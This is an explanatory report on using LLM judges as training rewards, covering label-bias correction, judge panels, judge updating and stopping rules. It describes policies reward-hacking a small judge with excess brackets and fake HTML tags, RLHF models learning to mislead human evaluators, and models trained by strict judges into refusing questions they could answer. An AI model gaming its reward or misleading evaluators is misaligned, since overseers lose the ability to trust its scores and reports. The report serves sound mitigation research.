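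Giving a small judge the correct answer may not keep its scores reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used Qwen2.5 1.5B to score solutions to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5. The judge's prompt included the true answer, yet the policy soon learned to raise its score with excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on test questions peaked early.

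### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

If people label some of the pairs that a judge has labelled, the developer can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies this idea to DPO. The method corrects any difference between the judge's preferences and people's, whether length, style or something else causes it. It has three steps:

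1. Calculate the DPO loss on the full dataset with the judge's labels.
2. On the pairs that people also labelled, calculate the loss once with the judge's labels and once with the human labels. The difference estimates how much the judge's bias changes the loss.
3. Subtract this difference from the first loss, and train the policy on the result.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs of equally good answers and chooses the longer answer 60% of the time. People label 500 of the pairs and choose the longer answer half the time. The table compares a policy that has no preference for length with one that has learned the judge's preference exactly, which corresponds to a DPO margin of 0.41.

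| | No preference for length | The judge's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the judge's labels | 0.693 | 0.673 |
| Estimated effect of bias | 0 | −0.041 |
| Corrected loss | 0.693 | 0.714 |

The policy that prefers longer answers has a lower loss on the judge's labels, but the policy with no length preference has a lower corrected loss. The correction is an estimate, and its error can be large relative to the bias. If the judge and the human labellers disagree on 30% of pairs, a 10-point bias measured on 500 pairs has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

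If the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the rest, the method also has to weight them. For example, a pair gets a weight of four if each of its answers is twice as likely under the model that wrote the main dataset as under the model that wrote the pair. Getting these weights wrong adds another error.

The paper proves an upper limit on how much less reward the corrected policy earns than the best possible policy. One part of the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of AI labels. Another grows with the square root of the ratio of the disagreement rate to the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed for the same guarantee. A third part comes from errors in the weights.

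The guarantee assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the policy can represent them, and that no relevant answer is extremely unlikely under the reference model. It also assumes that the policy's complexity is limited. When a human and the judge disagree on a pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the policy moves towards the human's choice, so a flexible model could overfit to a few human labels.

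The researchers tested the method with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the first three tests below, they flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. In the fourth, Qwen3-1.7B acted as the judge, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B stood in for people. The figures are win rates, measured against the SFT model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

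| Test | DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weaker model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The fourth test is the most relevant because random label flips are noise, not a systematic bias. The correction recovered 60% of the gap in that test, compared with about 90% or more for summaries and dialogue with flipped labels. The researchers didn't train a policy on the human-labelled fifth alone, so the tests don't show how much the AI labels added.

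A second version of the method corrects IPO instead of DPO. It doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula and compares newly sampled answers during training. If the estimates are accurate enough and AI labels far outnumber human ones, it reaches the lowest possible statistical error for large samples. With real model-written labels on summaries, it raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, compared with 84.3% when the better annotator provided every label. As the policy changes, fewer of the original human-labelled answers resemble its outputs, so the correction becomes less reliable.

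Such methods can save only a limited amount of human labelling. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues for the related problem of evaluating models. The proof shows that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

### Panels of judges

Developers can also combine several judges so that the others outvote one judge's mistakes. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, on questions that 100 people had also answered. The number of effectively independent votes is:

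effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had only 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give fewer than 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member, Qwen3-32B, 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. A developer would need human labels to know which judge was best, so a panel still protects against choosing a poor one.

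Using judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors on the RewardBench test were about as strongly correlated between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini judges (0.40). Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), panels of three or four models from different families were better than trained reward models at choosing among answers to reasoning questions, but they failed when all the models shared a misconception.

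Unlike those three studies, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* trained policies on a panel's verdicts, and the panel gave little protection. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. At first the judges accepted too many wrong answers, so the researchers raised the threshold for acceptance until a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

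At that threshold, the Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 98% of the held-out questions about former-state capitals that it had known before. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", models trained with such strict judges gave the correct capital for at least 90% of the questions they had refused, so they had kept the knowledge.

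A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models later refused questions about 85% and 95% of the capitals. Single judges from different companies had rejected largely the same correct answers, so they disagreed too little for a vote to correct many of their mistakes. Each of the five judges must also score every new answer, which takes five times as many judgements as using one judge.

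The researchers had more success with a reward that used no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer earned the reward, and otherwise only "I don't know" did. On new questions, the trained models scored on average within 0.2 points (out of 100) of models trained on the answer key, and refused only about a tenth of the questions about capitals of former states. Training with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave results 2.0 points better than training with this vote.

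This method needs short answers that a program can compare, and a sensible agreement threshold. In one of six combinations of model and dataset, answers shared by 29 of the 32 samples were right only about half the time, so a threshold of 20 rewarded too many errors. Checking a small labelled set before training would reveal this.

### Updating the judge on new answers

A policy may not produce answers that fool the judge until many steps into training. In the earlier example, training raised the share of answers with a feature the judge overrates from 0.1% to 96%. A sample of 50 current answers would then include about 48 with the feature, which is enough to train the judge not to reward it if whoever labels them recognises the problem.

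The web-agent system WebRL trains its reward model on the current policy's own attempts at tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes this as a way to reduce the mismatch between the judge's training data and the attempts it now scores, but calls robustness under sustained training an open challenge. Updating a judge can also make it worse. When Zhu and colleagues trained a weak model on its own verdicts, its errors damaged the next round's judge, and a frozen judge did much less harm.

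None of the experiments above compared a frozen LLM judge with one updated on new human labels, so it is unclear how much such updates help or how often a developer would need them. Each update requires more labels, and scores from before and after it aren't directly comparable. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than updating because the policy helps the judge, but they didn't compare the two.

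### Limiting training and knowing when to stop

Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients during training, which steers the policy away from solutions where a small change in its parameters would change the reward a lot. In the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, gradient regularisation and a KL penalty both prevented the worst hacking, and gradient regularisation gave higher final accuracy. However, Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty failed at four different weights, so a method that works in one setting may not work in another.

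The gradient also grew when hacking began, so its size could warn a developer who has no correct answers to check against. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that regularizing the gradient could even cause hacking with some reward functions, in which case the gradient's size would be misleading.

The most direct stopping rule is to have people grade the policy's answers to held-out prompts at regular intervals, and to keep the version they grade highest. None of the studies above tested this rule. Yuan and colleagues came closest by using Claude 2 to decide when to stop their DPO runs, but another model can make the same errors as the training judge.

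The number of graded answers needed depends on how small a decline in accuracy the developer wants to catch. If accuracy is about 73%, detecting a 10-point fall at two standard errors takes around 160 graded answers from each version of the policy, while detecting a two-point fall takes around 4,000. Using the same prompts each time reduces these numbers. For expert work that takes an hour to grade, even 160 answers take 160 hours. Human graders can also be fooled. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned through RLHF to mislead human evaluators.

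An average score can also miss a serious failure. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, models trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often. These totals are almost the same, even though the strict judges had caused the models to stop answering most questions in one category. The researchers recommend having the judge score a checked sample before training, counting its rejections by type of question, and counting the model's refusals the same way after training.
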